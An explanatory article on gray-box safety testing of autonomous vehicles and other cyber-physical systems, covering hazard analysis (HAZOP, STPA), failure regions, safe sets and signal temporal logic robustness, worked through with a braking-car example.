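# Gray-box safety testing with domain knowledge, backtracking and temporal logic

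## What gray-box safety testing is and what it tries to find

Gray-box safety testing is the search for conditions under which an autonomous system, such as an automated car, a drone or a self-steering ship, has an accident or breaks a safety rule. The testers know only part of how the system works, and they use that knowledge to choose which situations to try. Their knowledge may come from engineers who have watched similar systems fail, from physics, from a model fitted to recorded data, or from a safety requirement precise enough for a computer to check. Most tests run in simulators, because crashing real cars is expensive and the number of possible situations is endless.

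Regulators now ask for evidence from such tests. A United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to show that the car drives at least as well as a competent human, and UN News (2026) lists simulation, track tests and real-world trials as ways to show this.

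### Terms, and a car that has to stop

The system under test is the vehicle, robot or software whose safety is in question. A scenario is a starting situation together with the way the other actors and disturbances behave afterwards: the car in front, the pedestrian, the wind. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, write a scenario as a rule for stepping forward in time:

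s(t+1) = f(s(t); ω(t))

Here s(t) lists the state of the system and of every other actor at time t, and ω(t) collects the disturbances and uncertainties. The function f contains the system's controller, which the tester may not know, and the behaviour of the other actors, which the tester chooses. Applying the rule repeatedly from a starting state s(0) produces a list of states, called a run. The failure set consists of the states that are accidents in themselves, such as two cars touching.

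The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The European Commission uses the term in law, defining automated valet parking as a parking feature that works within such a domain. Weng and colleagues point out that the domain a designer specifies may differ from the one in which the product actually stays safe.

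A simple car will serve as an example throughout. It drives straight at speed v, in metres per second, towards a stationary obstacle d metres ahead. Its controller demands a deceleration of 0.8 g, or 7.85 m/s², and the brakes deliver a share b of that, somewhere between 0 and 1. A car that slows at a constant rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. Put 7.85·b in place of a, and the car fails to stop in time if

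v² > 2 · b · 7.85 · d

At 15 m/s (54 km/h) it needs 14.3 m with full brakes, 28.7 m with half and 57.3 m with a quarter. The formula applies when braking starts at once and b stays constant during the stop. A one-second delay before braking would add 15 m to each distance.

### How much the tester knows

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) sorts testing methods by the information they use. In a cyber-physical system, such as a car or an aircraft, software and physical parts interact over time. A system is white-box if the tester can describe it analytically or in a formal modelling language, and black-box if the tester does not know its model or cannot reason about it because it is too complex. The survey defines gray-box only as what "lies in between".

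Whether a system is a white, gray or black box depends on the tester as well as on the system. Engineers can prove properties of a small neural network from its weights. With millions or billions of weights, the proof methods generally fail, and engineers have to treat the network as a black box even though they have all its weights. Sometimes the internals are hidden on purpose. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) tests a ship's collision avoidance in a simulation that can link parts from different suppliers, who may provide compiled code to protect their intellectual property.

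Suppose the braking car crashes when it starts at 15 m/s, 40 m from the obstacle. A black-box tester learns only that this run ends in a crash. On the strict account in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (2020), such a tester knows nothing about the system's behavior beyond what interaction with it has shown. A gray-box tester who knows the stopping formula, but not b, can also infer the results of other runs. The crash means that b is below 15²/(2 · 7.85 · 40), or about 0.36. With brakes that weak, the car must also crash from any shorter distance at 15 m/s, from 40 m at any higher speed, and from 71 m at 20 m/s.

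This reasoning assumes that b is constant. If the road was wet during that one run, or if the brakes behave differently at 20 m/s, the prediction for 71 m may be wrong, and the tester could study the original crash at length without noticing. A second run, at 20 m/s from 71 m, could expose the mistake.

### Four things that testing can produce

The most modest goal is to find one failing run, which is called falsification. For example, a test might find that a car with half its braking power fails when it is travelling at 15 m/s, 20 m from the obstacle. Engineers can replay the run, look at what went wrong and fix it. Corso and colleagues refine this by searching for the single most likely failure under a probability model of the disturbances, so that engineers don't have to study freak accidents.

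A failure rate is the share of scenarios, drawn from a stated distribution, that end in failure. It's the natural figure for deciding whether to approve a product, but establishing that a failure rate is very low takes many runs. If a tester has seen no failures and wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the general-purpose inequality that Corso and colleagues give for this case requires about 18,400 runs. An exact binomial calculation requires only 299, but even that rises to about three million if the target is one failure in a million.

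A failure region is the set of starting conditions and parameters from which the system ends in the failure set. For the braking car, it is every combination of v, d and b that satisfies the inequality above. Its boundary is a curved surface. Halving b doubles the distance the car needs to stop, while doubling v quadruples it, so a car with perfect brakes at 30 m/s needs the same 57.3 m as a car with a quarter of its braking at 15 m/s. The region is also in one piece, because adding speed, reducing distance or weakening the brakes in any failing combination gives another failing combination. Failure regions in real systems rarely have such a simple shape. Sitorus and colleagues give a general definition, the set of all parameter values and inputs that violate the requirement, although their method searches for individual collisions.

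A safe set is a set of states that contains no failure and that the system, once inside, does not leave. For the braking car with b fixed and the brakes on, one example is the set of all states in which v² is at most 2·b·7.85·d. Both sides of this inequality fall by 2·b·7.85 for each metre the car travels, so if it holds at the start, it holds until the car stops.

In this example the safe set is everything outside the failure region, but crash-free runs don't always map it out, because a run can end before the crash happens. A car with half brakes that starts 28 m from the obstacle at 15 m/s needs 28.7 m to stop, so it will crash. A test that ends after two seconds records no crash, because the car has covered only 22 m by then and is still moving at 7 m/s.

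Safe sets can also be wrong because the model used to calculate them is wrong. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, study a car that must brake behind another. They calculate a set of supposedly good starting conditions by assuming that the car can brake at 8 m/s², then simulate a car that can brake at only 3 m/s². At 15 m/s, the assumed car needs 14.1 m to stop and the simulated car needs 37.5 m. If the simulated car starts between those distances from a stationary obstacle, it is inside the "good" set but crashes. Dietrich and colleagues describe where in the set the failures lie and separately give an upper bound on their probability.

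The two answers are worth separating because systems with the same failure rate can fail in quite different scenarios. For example, suppose two cars each travel at 15 m/s towards an obstacle that is equally likely to be at any distance up to 100 m, and the road is wet in half of all scenarios. Car A always has half its braking power, while Car B has full braking power on a dry road and a third of it on a wet one.

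| | Crashes on a dry road if d is below | Crashes on a wet road if d is below | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 28.7 m | 28.7 m | 28.7% |
| Car B | 14.3 m | 43.0 m | 28.7% |

With the obstacle at 20 m on a dry road, car A crashes and car B stops. At 35 m on a wet road, car A stops and car B crashes. Car A needs new brakes, whereas the maker of car B could prevent many of its crashes by narrowing its operational design domain to exclude wet roads. In a place where only a tenth of the scenarios are wet, car A's failure rate stays the same and car B's drops to 17.2%, even though neither car's failure region has changed.

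A tester can calculate the failure rate from the failure region and the distribution of scenarios, but can't recover the region from the rate. Weng and colleagues make a similar complaint that both falsification and failure rates leave it unclear which states are likely to lead to failure.

### The black-box methods next door

The standard survey, by Corso and colleagues, divides the methods that gray-box testing builds on or competes with into four families.

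| Family | How it finds failures | What it needs | Where it struggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization | Adjusts a whole sequence of disturbances to lower a safety score | Only the score of each run | Long runs, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially |
| Path planning | Grows a tree of reachable states towards the failure set | The state of the environment, and usually a simulator that can restart from a chosen state | Randomness and long runs |
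| Reinforcement learning | Learns a policy that picks the next disturbance from the current state | Usually the state of the environment, and many training runs | Brittle, sample-hungry training |
| Importance sampling | Makes failures artificially common, then weights the results to recover the true rate | A probability model of the disturbances | A badly chosen sampling distribution, which makes the estimate noisy |

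These methods treat the system under test as a black box, but they still use a good deal of expert knowledge. Experts may supply the probability model of the disturbances. The safety score may include rules of thumb from the field. For example, Corso and colleagues cite work that penalizes simulated drivers for breaking traffic law, so that the search doesn't produce too many absurd accidents.

The survey's three tasks are falsification, most-likely failure and failure probability, and Sitorus and colleagues still use them in 2026. None of them outputs a failure region, although the survey mentions finding regions of safe operation as one use of falsification. Newer teaching material covers more. The MIT Press textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, goes on from sampling to reachability analysis, which calculates the states a system can reach. Three of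 its four authors also co-wrote the survey, and its trade listing gives a publication date of around 10 November 2026. Stanford University's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* begins with fitting and validating models and specifying properties, which a gray-box tester also has to do before searching for failures.

### Where the gray-box grouping comes from

The grouping of these methods as "gray-box" comes from a short passage in the introduction of the 2021 letter by Weng and colleagues. Their two examples are the backtracking process algorithm, which searches backward from an accident for probable paths to it, and approaches based on temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that involve time. They write that such methods often rely on heuristics, expert knowledge and a model of part of the system.

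Weng and colleagues needed a name for the work that relies on domain knowledge because they were proposing a data-driven alternative, which estimates a safe set from sampled runs. The two examples have little else in common, so the name describes only a loose grouping.

Whether using temporal logic makes a test gray-box is also open to dispute. Corso and colleagues treat writing a requirement in temporal logic as the normal first step of *black-box* testing, which is reasonable because anyone can check a requirement such as "the car never touches the obstacle" from outside, without knowing how the brakes work. The argument for calling it gray-box is that someone had to know which events matter and how close is too close, and that the margin by which each run meets the requirement can then guide the search. On the narrower reading, a temporal logic search is gray-box only when the tester adds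 some knowledge of the system's workings, such as the stopping formula. For judging a particular study, the label matters less than the study's assumptions.

The term "gray-box" has another meaning in software. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs to try to break it. A gray-box fuzzer typically instruments the code to record which parts of the program each run reaches, then builds new inputs from the ones that reached something new. *White-box Fuzzing RPC-based APIs with EvoMaster* (2022) defines gray-box more loosely, as having partial information on the internal details. *Effective grey-box testing with partial FSM models* (2021) requires only that testers can see which inputs the system currently accepts, such as whether a card slot is mechanically open or shut. In AI auditing, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts access to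 a neural network's inner activations or sampling probabilities as grey-box.

In these other uses, the extra information comes from the system itself. For example, an instrumented program records which branches it took. The gray-box tester of an automated car mostly supplies the information, as a formula, a fitted model or an expert's hunch about wet roads, and any of these can be wrong about the car being tested.

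## Choosing the hazard and listing what is known about the system

A car safety test needs a particular accident to look for, numbers for the starting situation, and a list of which parts are working, because nobody can directly test whether a car is safe. Teaching material from RoboticLab divides this preparation into three levels. A functional scenario is a plain description, such as a car overtaking a slower one. A logical scenario gives each quantity a range, and a concrete scenario picks one value from every range. Engineers also have to decide what the vehicle should do about each hazard, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) includes that decision in the same analysis.

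In *Identification of Risk Significant Automotive Scenarios Under Hardware Failures*, Hejase, Kurt and colleagues (2018) chose their hazard, a collision with a stationary vehicle in a town, from a list of pre-crash scenarios published by the US Department of Transportation. They then listed six variables and one component that could fail, and divided each variable's range into numerical intervals.

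| Variable or component | Range or states | Intervals or states |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0 to 20 m/s | 5 |
| Position along the road | 0 to 600 m | 150 |
| Sideways speed | −5 to 5 m/s | 1 |
| Position across the road | −6 to 6 m | 1 |
| Heading | −60° to 60° | 1 |
| Turning rate | −0.5 to 0.5 rad/s | 1 |
| Brakes | Normal, half force, quarter force | 3 |

This gives 5 × 150 × 3 = 2,250 combinations. Four of the variables have only one interval, so the search can't distinguish a car driving straight ahead from one pointing 60 degrees off course. This simplification is reasonable if the car brakes in a straight line, but not if it skids.

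Some of the variables that matter aren't physical quantities. *The Backtracking Process Algorithm* (Hejase, Kurt and colleagues, 2018) summarizes a drone study in which the hazard is that the drone leaves its flight plan after losing its radio link. The analysts listed variables such as speed and altitude, but they also included the time since the link failed, from 0 to 300 seconds, because the drone's emergency actions depend on it. Their method assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, so any information about the past that affects what the drone does next has to be a variable.

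### HAZOP

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured way for a group of engineers to ask what could go wrong. According to the University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, engineers originally developed HAZOP for chemical plants, where they examined flows of material. For vehicles, they usually examine functions instead.

The group lists the system's functions and what each should do. It then applies a set of guide words to each function and records the harm each resulting deviation could cause and any protection that already exists. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, used seven guide words. Applied to brakes, they might give the following.

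| Guide word | Possible deviation |
|---|---|
| Loss of function | The brakes deliver no force |
| Less than intended | They deliver half the force |
| More than intended | The car stops so hard that the one behind hits it |
| Intermittent | The force comes and goes during the stop |
| Incorrect | Only the left brakes work, and the car swerves |
| Not requested | The brakes come on by themselves |
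| Locked function | The brakes stay at their last setting |

The stopping formula in the previous section covers only the first two rows, because it assumes a constant share of braking power and a car that travels straight. A tester who started with the formula might overlook the other five.

The guide words are harder to apply to software that perceives and plans. York's guidance notes that engineers have little advice on interpreting them for autonomous driving. Sun and colleagues interpret "less than intended" for perception as a larger error in an object's position, and "loss of function" for a planner as staying stuck in an old plan. They also point out that examining one module at a time overstates the danger if a later module corrects the error, and may understate it if the later module does not.

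Engineers can deal with this by working backwards. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) starts with dangerous behaviour at the vehicle's output, such as failing to brake for a stationary vehicle. It then works back to the sensors one component at a time to find what pattern of errors at each component's input could produce that behaviour.

### STPA

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for analyzing how the parts of a system control each other. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* bases it on a model in which accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. The method has four steps, shown here for a car approaching a pedestrian.

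1. The analysts define the accident, the hazard and the operating conditions. For example, the hazard might be that the car gets too close to a pedestrian in town.
2. They draw the control loop. The planner sends commands to the brakes, and the cameras and speed sensors report back to the planner.
3. They look for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would be dangerous in some situation. Sun and colleagues ask whether a command could be unnecessary, too strong or too weak, delivered incorrectly, early or late, or missing when the car needs it.
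4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about. Perhaps the planner brakes late because the perception software waits for several camera images before it reports a pedestrian.

In that last example, nothing has broken. The delay is there to prevent false alarms, so a list of faulty parts wouldn't include it. Analysts can use checklists for more ordinary causes. One by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, includes overheating, faulty memory, mistakes in the control algorithm and badly calibrated sensors.

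### How the WATonoBus study turned hazards into tests

Sun and colleagues applied STPA and HAZOP to WATonoBus, a low-speed autonomous shuttle on the University of Waterloo campus. They used STPA to draw the control loop, HAZOP to find malfunctions in each module, and STPA again to find unsafe control actions. They found 35 malfunctions and five main hazardous conditions for the vehicle as a whole. In one of them, the control module receives a request to move sideways but also changes the shuttle's speed.

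Sun and colleagues turned perception malfunctions into test parameters by adding errors of adjustable size to the true positions of objects in a simulator. One parameter could then stand in for bad weather, communication delays and poor localization. This takes much less work than simulating fog, but it assumes that fog acts like a position error, and a camera that misses a pedestrian altogether may behave quite differently. They suggest basing the errors on real-world data in future.

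They tested the planning software in three situations. In the simplest, the shuttle followed a lane while other vehicles' speeds varied in steps of 10 km/h up to 50 km/h. Its pass rate fell below the requirement once the position error reached about 0.47 m. They stopped increasing the error there because they assumed that software that fails a test will also fail harder ones. This let them skip at least 53% of the perception-error tests. The shuttle also tended to crash if it detected an object less than about one second before a collision.

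At a T-junction, the tests had five places for other vehicles. Each place could be empty or contain one of three types of vehicle, and there could be zero, one or two pedestrians, which makes 4⁵ × 3 = 3,072 configurations. Of these, 1,130 (37%) led to failures. The count gives every configuration equal weight, so 37% isn't a failure rate for real traffic. For example, all five places are occupied in 729 configurations and empty in only three.

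The third situation was pulling over at a bus stop, with 512 configurations and 100 tests of each. A larger share failed than at the junction. In some, another vehicle moved alongside the shuttle and kept blocking the stop.

Sun and colleagues use a "3-sigma" rule and consider a configuration that passes statistically 99.7% safe, which is a stronger claim than their test supports. By the binomial calculation in the previous section, 100 passes out of 100 show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Lowering that bound to 0.3% takes about 1,000 passes in a row.

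### Breaking the system down by function

Adding a sixth place for a vehicle to the T-junction would quadruple the number of configurations to 12,288. Analysts therefore need a principled way to decide what to leave out of each analysis.

Hejase and colleagues start with a functional hierarchy, which breaks the system's mission into phases and each phase into functions. They turn this into a finite state machine, a diagram of the phases and the events that move the system between them. For example, their car switches from tracking its lane to following a vehicle when it detects one within 100 m, and to collision avoidance when the gap becomes too short. They then divide each safety goal into hazards, so that avoiding all the hazards achieves the goal, provided the list is complete.

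The breakdown also lets different experts handle different phases. Hejase and colleagues warn that large systems typically have no single expert who can set up the whole analysis. In a later drone study, they split a flight in icy weather into cruise, initial descent, final descent and the flare just before touchdown, and analyzed each separately. Separate analyses can miss effects that carry over from one phase to the next. Ice that builds up during the cruise can cause an engine failure during landing, so the landing analysis needs to include it.

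Hejase, Barbier and colleagues (2020), in *A Validation Methodology for the Minimization of Unknown Unknowns*, extended the approach to scenarios that nobody has listed. They wanted to reduce the number of scenarios that analysts had failed to consider or that a search had missed because of a deficient model. Their method combines functional hierarchies, simulators with different levels of detail and a backward search from the accident. They tried it on an intersection preceded by a traffic light, where they found and fixed scenarios that led to undesirable events.

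Using several simulators helps reveal deficient models. If a car stops safely in a simple simulator but crashes in a detailed one, the simple one may lack something important, such as the delay before the brakes respond. Comparing simulators is much less useful for finding scenarios that nobody considered. If neither simulator includes cyclists, comparing their results won't reveal the omission. Even after finding some missing scenarios at one intersection, we don't know how many remain.

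A companion paper, *A Methodology for Model-Based Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2020), applied the hierarchy and backward search to a scenario with a pedestrian hidden from the car's view. It identified risks from misclassifying road users and from pedestrians who suddenly change their behaviour. Both risks involve how the car models other road users, which a list of mechanical parts wouldn't include.

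### The kinds of knowledge and how their errors show

By this stage, the tester's list mixes knowledge of very different quality. A failure rate may come from component records or, where reliable data is lacking, from an expert's opinion. Experts may also rank hazards by importance, as in the method Bolbot, Theotokatos and colleagues developed for an autonomous inland ship (*A novel risk assessment process*, 2021). Testers sometimes have partial access to the software too. In *Collaborative Vehicular Systems*, Özgüner, Fainekos and colleagues allow for gray-box access when a test must target a specific control mode.

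| Knowledge | Later step that uses it | How an error would show |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, such as stopping distances | Building the partial model; searching forward | Measured stops are consistently longer or shorter than predicted |
| Component failure data | Searching backward from the accident | Faults in service are more or less common than predicted |
| Expert ranking | Choosing what the forward search tries first | Randomly chosen tests find failures in scenarios that experts ranked low |
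| Logs of past runs | Fitting the partial model | The model predicts badly on recordings left out of the fitting |
| Partial code or model access | Writing requirements; targeting control modes | The running system enters a mode that the tester's version doesn't have |

Some of these errors take a long time to appear. Hejase and colleagues assume that each type of brake fault occurs at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in five million hours. A hundred cars driving day and night would take nearly six years to drive that many hours.

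### What experts leave out

The most serious error is to leave a variable or interaction off the list. In the WATonoBus study, testing revealed a deadlock that STPA had missed. The shuttle got stuck in the middle of the T-junction when other vehicles were in two particular places.

The tests could find this because both places were already on the list, even though the analysts had missed the interaction between them. The tests couldn't have found a failure involving a variable that wasn't on the list. For example, Sun and colleagues assumed that vehicles at the bus stop never reverse, while acknowledging that real drivers sometimes do, so no number of their bus-stop tests could show how the shuttle responds to a reversing car.

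Changing the method of analysis may not help either. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) compares three strategies that all start from the same kind of description of the system's functions. If that description omits a function, all three are likely to miss that function's hazards.

The deadlock is one confirmed omission, which isn't enough to estimate how much analysts miss. A tester could get a rough figure by having two teams list hazards separately. Suppose one lists 30 hazards, the other lists 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's hazards. If its 24 hazards are also 60% of the total, there are about 40, including about four on neither list. But engineers with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so the true number is probably higher.

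Language models could serve as another analyst. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool that uses them to complete parts of an STPA, and reports a high degree of accuracy on analyses that engineers and researchers had built. This is encouraging for saving time, but agreement with human analysts doesn't measure what they miss, because omitting a hazard that is also absent from the human analysis doesn't lower the model's accuracy. A tester would want to know how often the model omits hazards and how often it invents them, preferably checked against failures that turned up later.

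The software around the model can also go wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools, treating the language model, the validation software and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards it finds include unlogged model calls, results attributed to different model versions, and reports issued with unresolved validation errors.

Engineers will discover some omissions only once vehicles are on the road. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) recommends that vehicles detect, record and report scenarios that engineers haven't tested. The vehicle must still recognize that a scenario is new, which is difficult if what makes it new is something the vehicle doesn't measure.

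### Auditing the list

The best argument for expert lists is that other people can check them. An outsider can challenge a written assumption, such as that vehicles never reverse, much more easily than one an engineer has not written down. The French project PRISSMA calls for criteria to assess whether a manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks.

In the brake study, Hejase and colleagues give the fault rate per hour, and their method multiplies it by the length of a time step. Their steps last two-thirds of a second, so the probability per step should be about 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹. But their input table contains 2 × 10⁻⁷, apparently the unconverted hourly rate, and this is 5,400 times too high. The search discards any path to the accident with a probability below 10⁻⁸, so with the converted figure it would have discarded every path on which the brakes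 fail along the way.

An auditor can find that mistake with a calculator because the paper prints its inputs. Missing entries are harder to spot, but a list from another source can help. For example, the French transport ministry's DGITM (2025) draws on the highway code to generate scenarios. An auditor could check each rule in the code against the manufacturer's list, although this wouldn't reveal hazards that the code doesn't mention.

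## Writing the safety requirement in temporal logic

A computer can't check a hazard such as "the car gets too close to the obstacle" until someone decides how close is too close, when the rule applies and for how long. In temporal logic, engineers write those decisions as formulas, each of which is either true or false of a given run. Linear temporal logic (LTL) takes statements about single moments, joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators for time:

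- "Always p" means that p holds at every moment from now on.
- "Eventually p" means that p holds now or at some later moment.
- "p until q" means that q holds at some moment and p holds at every moment before it.

In LTL, "until" is stricter than in ordinary English. "The brakes stay on until the car stops" is false if the car never stops, even if the brakes stay on throughout.

Some of these requirements are hard to check because every test has to end. A single bad moment violates an "always" requirement, but no recording can prove that "eventually the car stops" was violated, because the car might stop just after the recording ends. *Automated Requirements-Based Testing of Black-Box Reactive Systems* (Narizzano, Pulina and colleagues, 2020) treats the end of the recording as the end of time, so an event that hasn't happened by then counts as missing. For vehicles, a deadline is usually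 better, because braking too late can be unsafe.

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds deadlines and works directly with measured quantities. It can also express requirements that a simple limit can't. Quilbeuf, Barbier and colleagues give passenger comfort as an example in *Statistical Model Checking Applied on Perception and Decision-making Systems for Autonomous Driving*. Acceleration should generally stay within a bound but may exceed it briefly. With a bound of 3 m/s², this could be written as "always, if acceleration is above 3, then within half a second it is at most 3".

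### STL and its robustness number

Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, define the language in one line:

φ ::= true | x ≥ 0 | not φ | φ and φ | φ until[a,b] φ

A formula φ is any of the items on the right, most of which contain smaller formulas. The quantity x can be anything calculated from the recording, so "the distance d is at least 2 m" becomes d − 2 ≥ 0. The numbers a and b are the start and end of a time window, in seconds from the current moment. The other operators are abbreviations. "Eventually[a,b] φ" stands for "true until[a,b] φ", "always φ" for "not eventually not φ", and "if φ then ψ" for "not φ, or ψ".

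A run that keeps 2.01 m from the obstacle and one that keeps 20 m both satisfy "always at least 2 m", but the tester would want to know that the first nearly failed. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) therefore replaced true and false with a number, now called robustness. It used metric temporal logic, which is closely related to STL, and *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) developed the idea for STL. The robustness of a formula is computed from the robustness of its parts.

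| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | The value of x at t |
| not φ | Minus the robustness of φ |
| φ and ψ | The smaller of the two |
| φ or ψ | The larger of the two |
| always[a,b] φ | The lowest robustness of φ between t + a and t + b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | The highest robustness of φ between t + a and t + b |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | For each moment in the window, take the smaller of ψ's robustness then and φ's lowest robustness from t up to then; the highest of these is the answer |

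Suppose the braking car has weak brakes and records its distance from the obstacle once a second as 20, 12, 6, 2.5 and 1.0 m. The distance must always stay above 2 m. Subtracting 2 from each reading gives 18, 10, 4, 0.5 and −1.0. The "always" operator takes the lowest of these values, so the robustness is −1.0. The car came 1 m closer to the obstacle than the requirement allows, although it didn't hit it.

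Donzé and colleagues prove that a run satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. If the robustness is zero, the run could do either. They also prove that when the robustness is positive, any run that differs from this one by less than that amount at every moment also satisfies the formula. If the car had stopped at 2.5 m, the robustness would have been 0.5, so a sensor error of 0.4 m couldn't have changed the verdict.

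Now add a second requirement: whenever the car is within 10 m of the obstacle, its deceleration must reach at least 2.5 m/s² within half a second. For a four-second recording this is

always[0,3.5] (if d ≤ 10 then eventually[0,0.5] a ≥ 2.5)

The outer window ends at 3.5 s because the recording contains no later half-second to check. One reading per second is too coarse for this clause, so the table shows the same run at half-second intervals, starting when the car is within 10 m.

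| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Highest deceleration within 0.5 s | Amount above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.7 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | – | – |

Since "if close then brake" means "not close, or brake", its robustness at each moment is the larger of d − 10 and the last column. Before 1.5 s the car is more than 10 m away, so d − 10 is positive and the clause holds whether or not the car brakes. From then on d − 10 falls from −1.3 to −8.5 and the last column is larger, so the robustness equals the last column. The lowest robustness over the run is −0.5. Joining the two requirements with "and" takes the smaller of −1.0 and −0.5, so the overall robustness is −1.0.

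Donzé and colleagues also found a way to calculate robustness in time proportional to the number of recorded points. This is fast enough to score every simulated run, so a search for failures can try to minimize robustness.

A car can break a rule between readings. Fainekos and Pappas show that robustness can rule this out if the tester knows how fast the measured quantity can change. For example, if the car never exceeds 8 m/s and records its distance every 0.1 s, the distance can change by at most 0.8 m between readings. If every reading is more than 0.8 m above the minimum distance, the distance also stayed above the minimum between readings. With one reading per second, every reading would have to be more than 8 m above the minimum.

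### Where the number misleads

The total of −1.0 doesn't show that the car also broke the braking rule. It also depends on the choice of units, because it comes from comparing metres with metres per second squared. If the car logs its deceleration in centimetres per second squared, the −0.5 in the table becomes −50. The larger of −50 and d − 10 is then d − 10, so the braking clause scores −8.5 and the total changes from −1.0 to −8.5. The car did the same thing in both cases, and −8.5 only means that it was 8.5 m inside the 10 m zone at 3.5 s.

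The same effect can hide how serious a failure is. If the car is 9.9 m from the obstacle with its brakes off, the braking part is 2.5 m/s² short, but the clause scores only −0.1 because the car is only 0.1 m inside the zone.

The usual remedy is to divide each quantity by a typical size before comparing, for example distances by 2 m and decelerations by 2.5 m/s². Changing the units then makes no difference. But choosing those sizes means deciding how many metres of missing distance are as bad as 1 m/s² of missing deceleration. Fainekos and Pappas's definition needs a similar choice, since it uses a single distance function covering every quantity to measure how far apart two states are. A tester can avoid the choice by reporting each clause separately, but then a search has no single score to lower.

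Another problem is that the score for "always" depends only on the worst reading. A car that sits 1.0 m from the obstacle throughout the recording scores −1.0, the same as the braking car, which was too close only at the last reading. If any reading breaks the rule, one can count every acceptable reading as zero and then average, which gives the braking car −0.2 and the stationary one −1.0. A plain average of all the readings would give the braking car 6.3, which is positive even though the car broke the rule.

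*Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) mentions an alternative, *arithmetic-geometric robustness*, that uses averages in this way. The resulting number no longer measures how large a disturbance could be without changing the verdict. Averaging also dilutes short failures. A single reading 1 m below the limit among a thousand acceptable ones scores −0.001, even if that reading is a collision.

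If the length of a violation matters, it may be better to include it in the requirement. Plain STL can't limit the total time a condition holds across separate intervals, so *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator that sums the time steps at which the condition holds and compares the total with a threshold. An engineer could then require that the car spend no more than one second in total within 3 m of the vehicle in front.

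Deadlines need a different measure. Suppose the car must brake within 0.5 s but brakes hard only after 0.6 s. The braking part on its own scores −2.5, the same as if the car had never braked. Donzé and Maler also cover robustness in time, which measures how far events could shift before the verdict changes. A car that braked a tenth of a second late would then score close to zero. In *Towards a Theory of Robust Quantitative Semantics for Signal Temporal Logic*, Jeannin, Chen and colleagues propose a general form for the competing definitions of robustness and the conditions a definition must meet to be sound. These conditions are useful because a new score with the wrong sign would make violations look like passes.

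Even the standard number can understate how much disturbance a run can withstand before it breaks the formula. In an example adapted from Fainekos and Pappas, "the car's distance is always at least 10 m or at most 10 m" is true of every run, so no disturbance could break it. But when the car is exactly 10 m away, both halves score zero and so does the whole formula. The number is exact for a run that satisfies a formula made only from "and", "always" and simple comparisons, but it can be too low if the formula contains "or", "eventually" or "until".

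### Requirements on what the car perceives

STL works on a fixed list of quantities, such as speed and distance, but a camera's software produces a list of objects that changes from one image to the next. Pedestrians appear and vanish, and the software may change how it classifies them. Inconsistent classification mattered in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. According to Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, several sensors detected the pedestrian, but the software didn't classify her consistently and so couldn't predict her path.

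*Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles Using Quality Temporal Logic* (Dokhanchi, Amor and colleagues, 2018) introduced a language for this problem called timed quality temporal logic. It adds the phrases "for every object in this image" and "there is an object in this image", and lets a formula store the time of one image so it can compare an object there with objects in later images. Each object has an identity number, a label, a probability that the label is right, and a box marking its position in the image.

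CPS-VO's *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* gives an example in words. If the software labels an object a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, it should still label that object a cyclist with a probability above 0.6 in each of the next five images. A tester can check this without knowing whether the object was a cyclist, which saves a great deal of manual labelling. However, software that consistently mistakes a cyclist for a car will pass.

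The example comes from tests of SqueezeDet, an object detector, on KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. Hekmatnejad and colleagues show a sequence in which the detector labels the same person a cyclist in the first two images and a pedestrian in the third. Arizona State University's patent *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles* relaxes the cyclist requirement so that the software may instead report a pedestrian with a probability above 0.6, provided the centre of its box is less than 40 pixels from the centre of the original cyclist's box. The recording passes this relaxed requirement.

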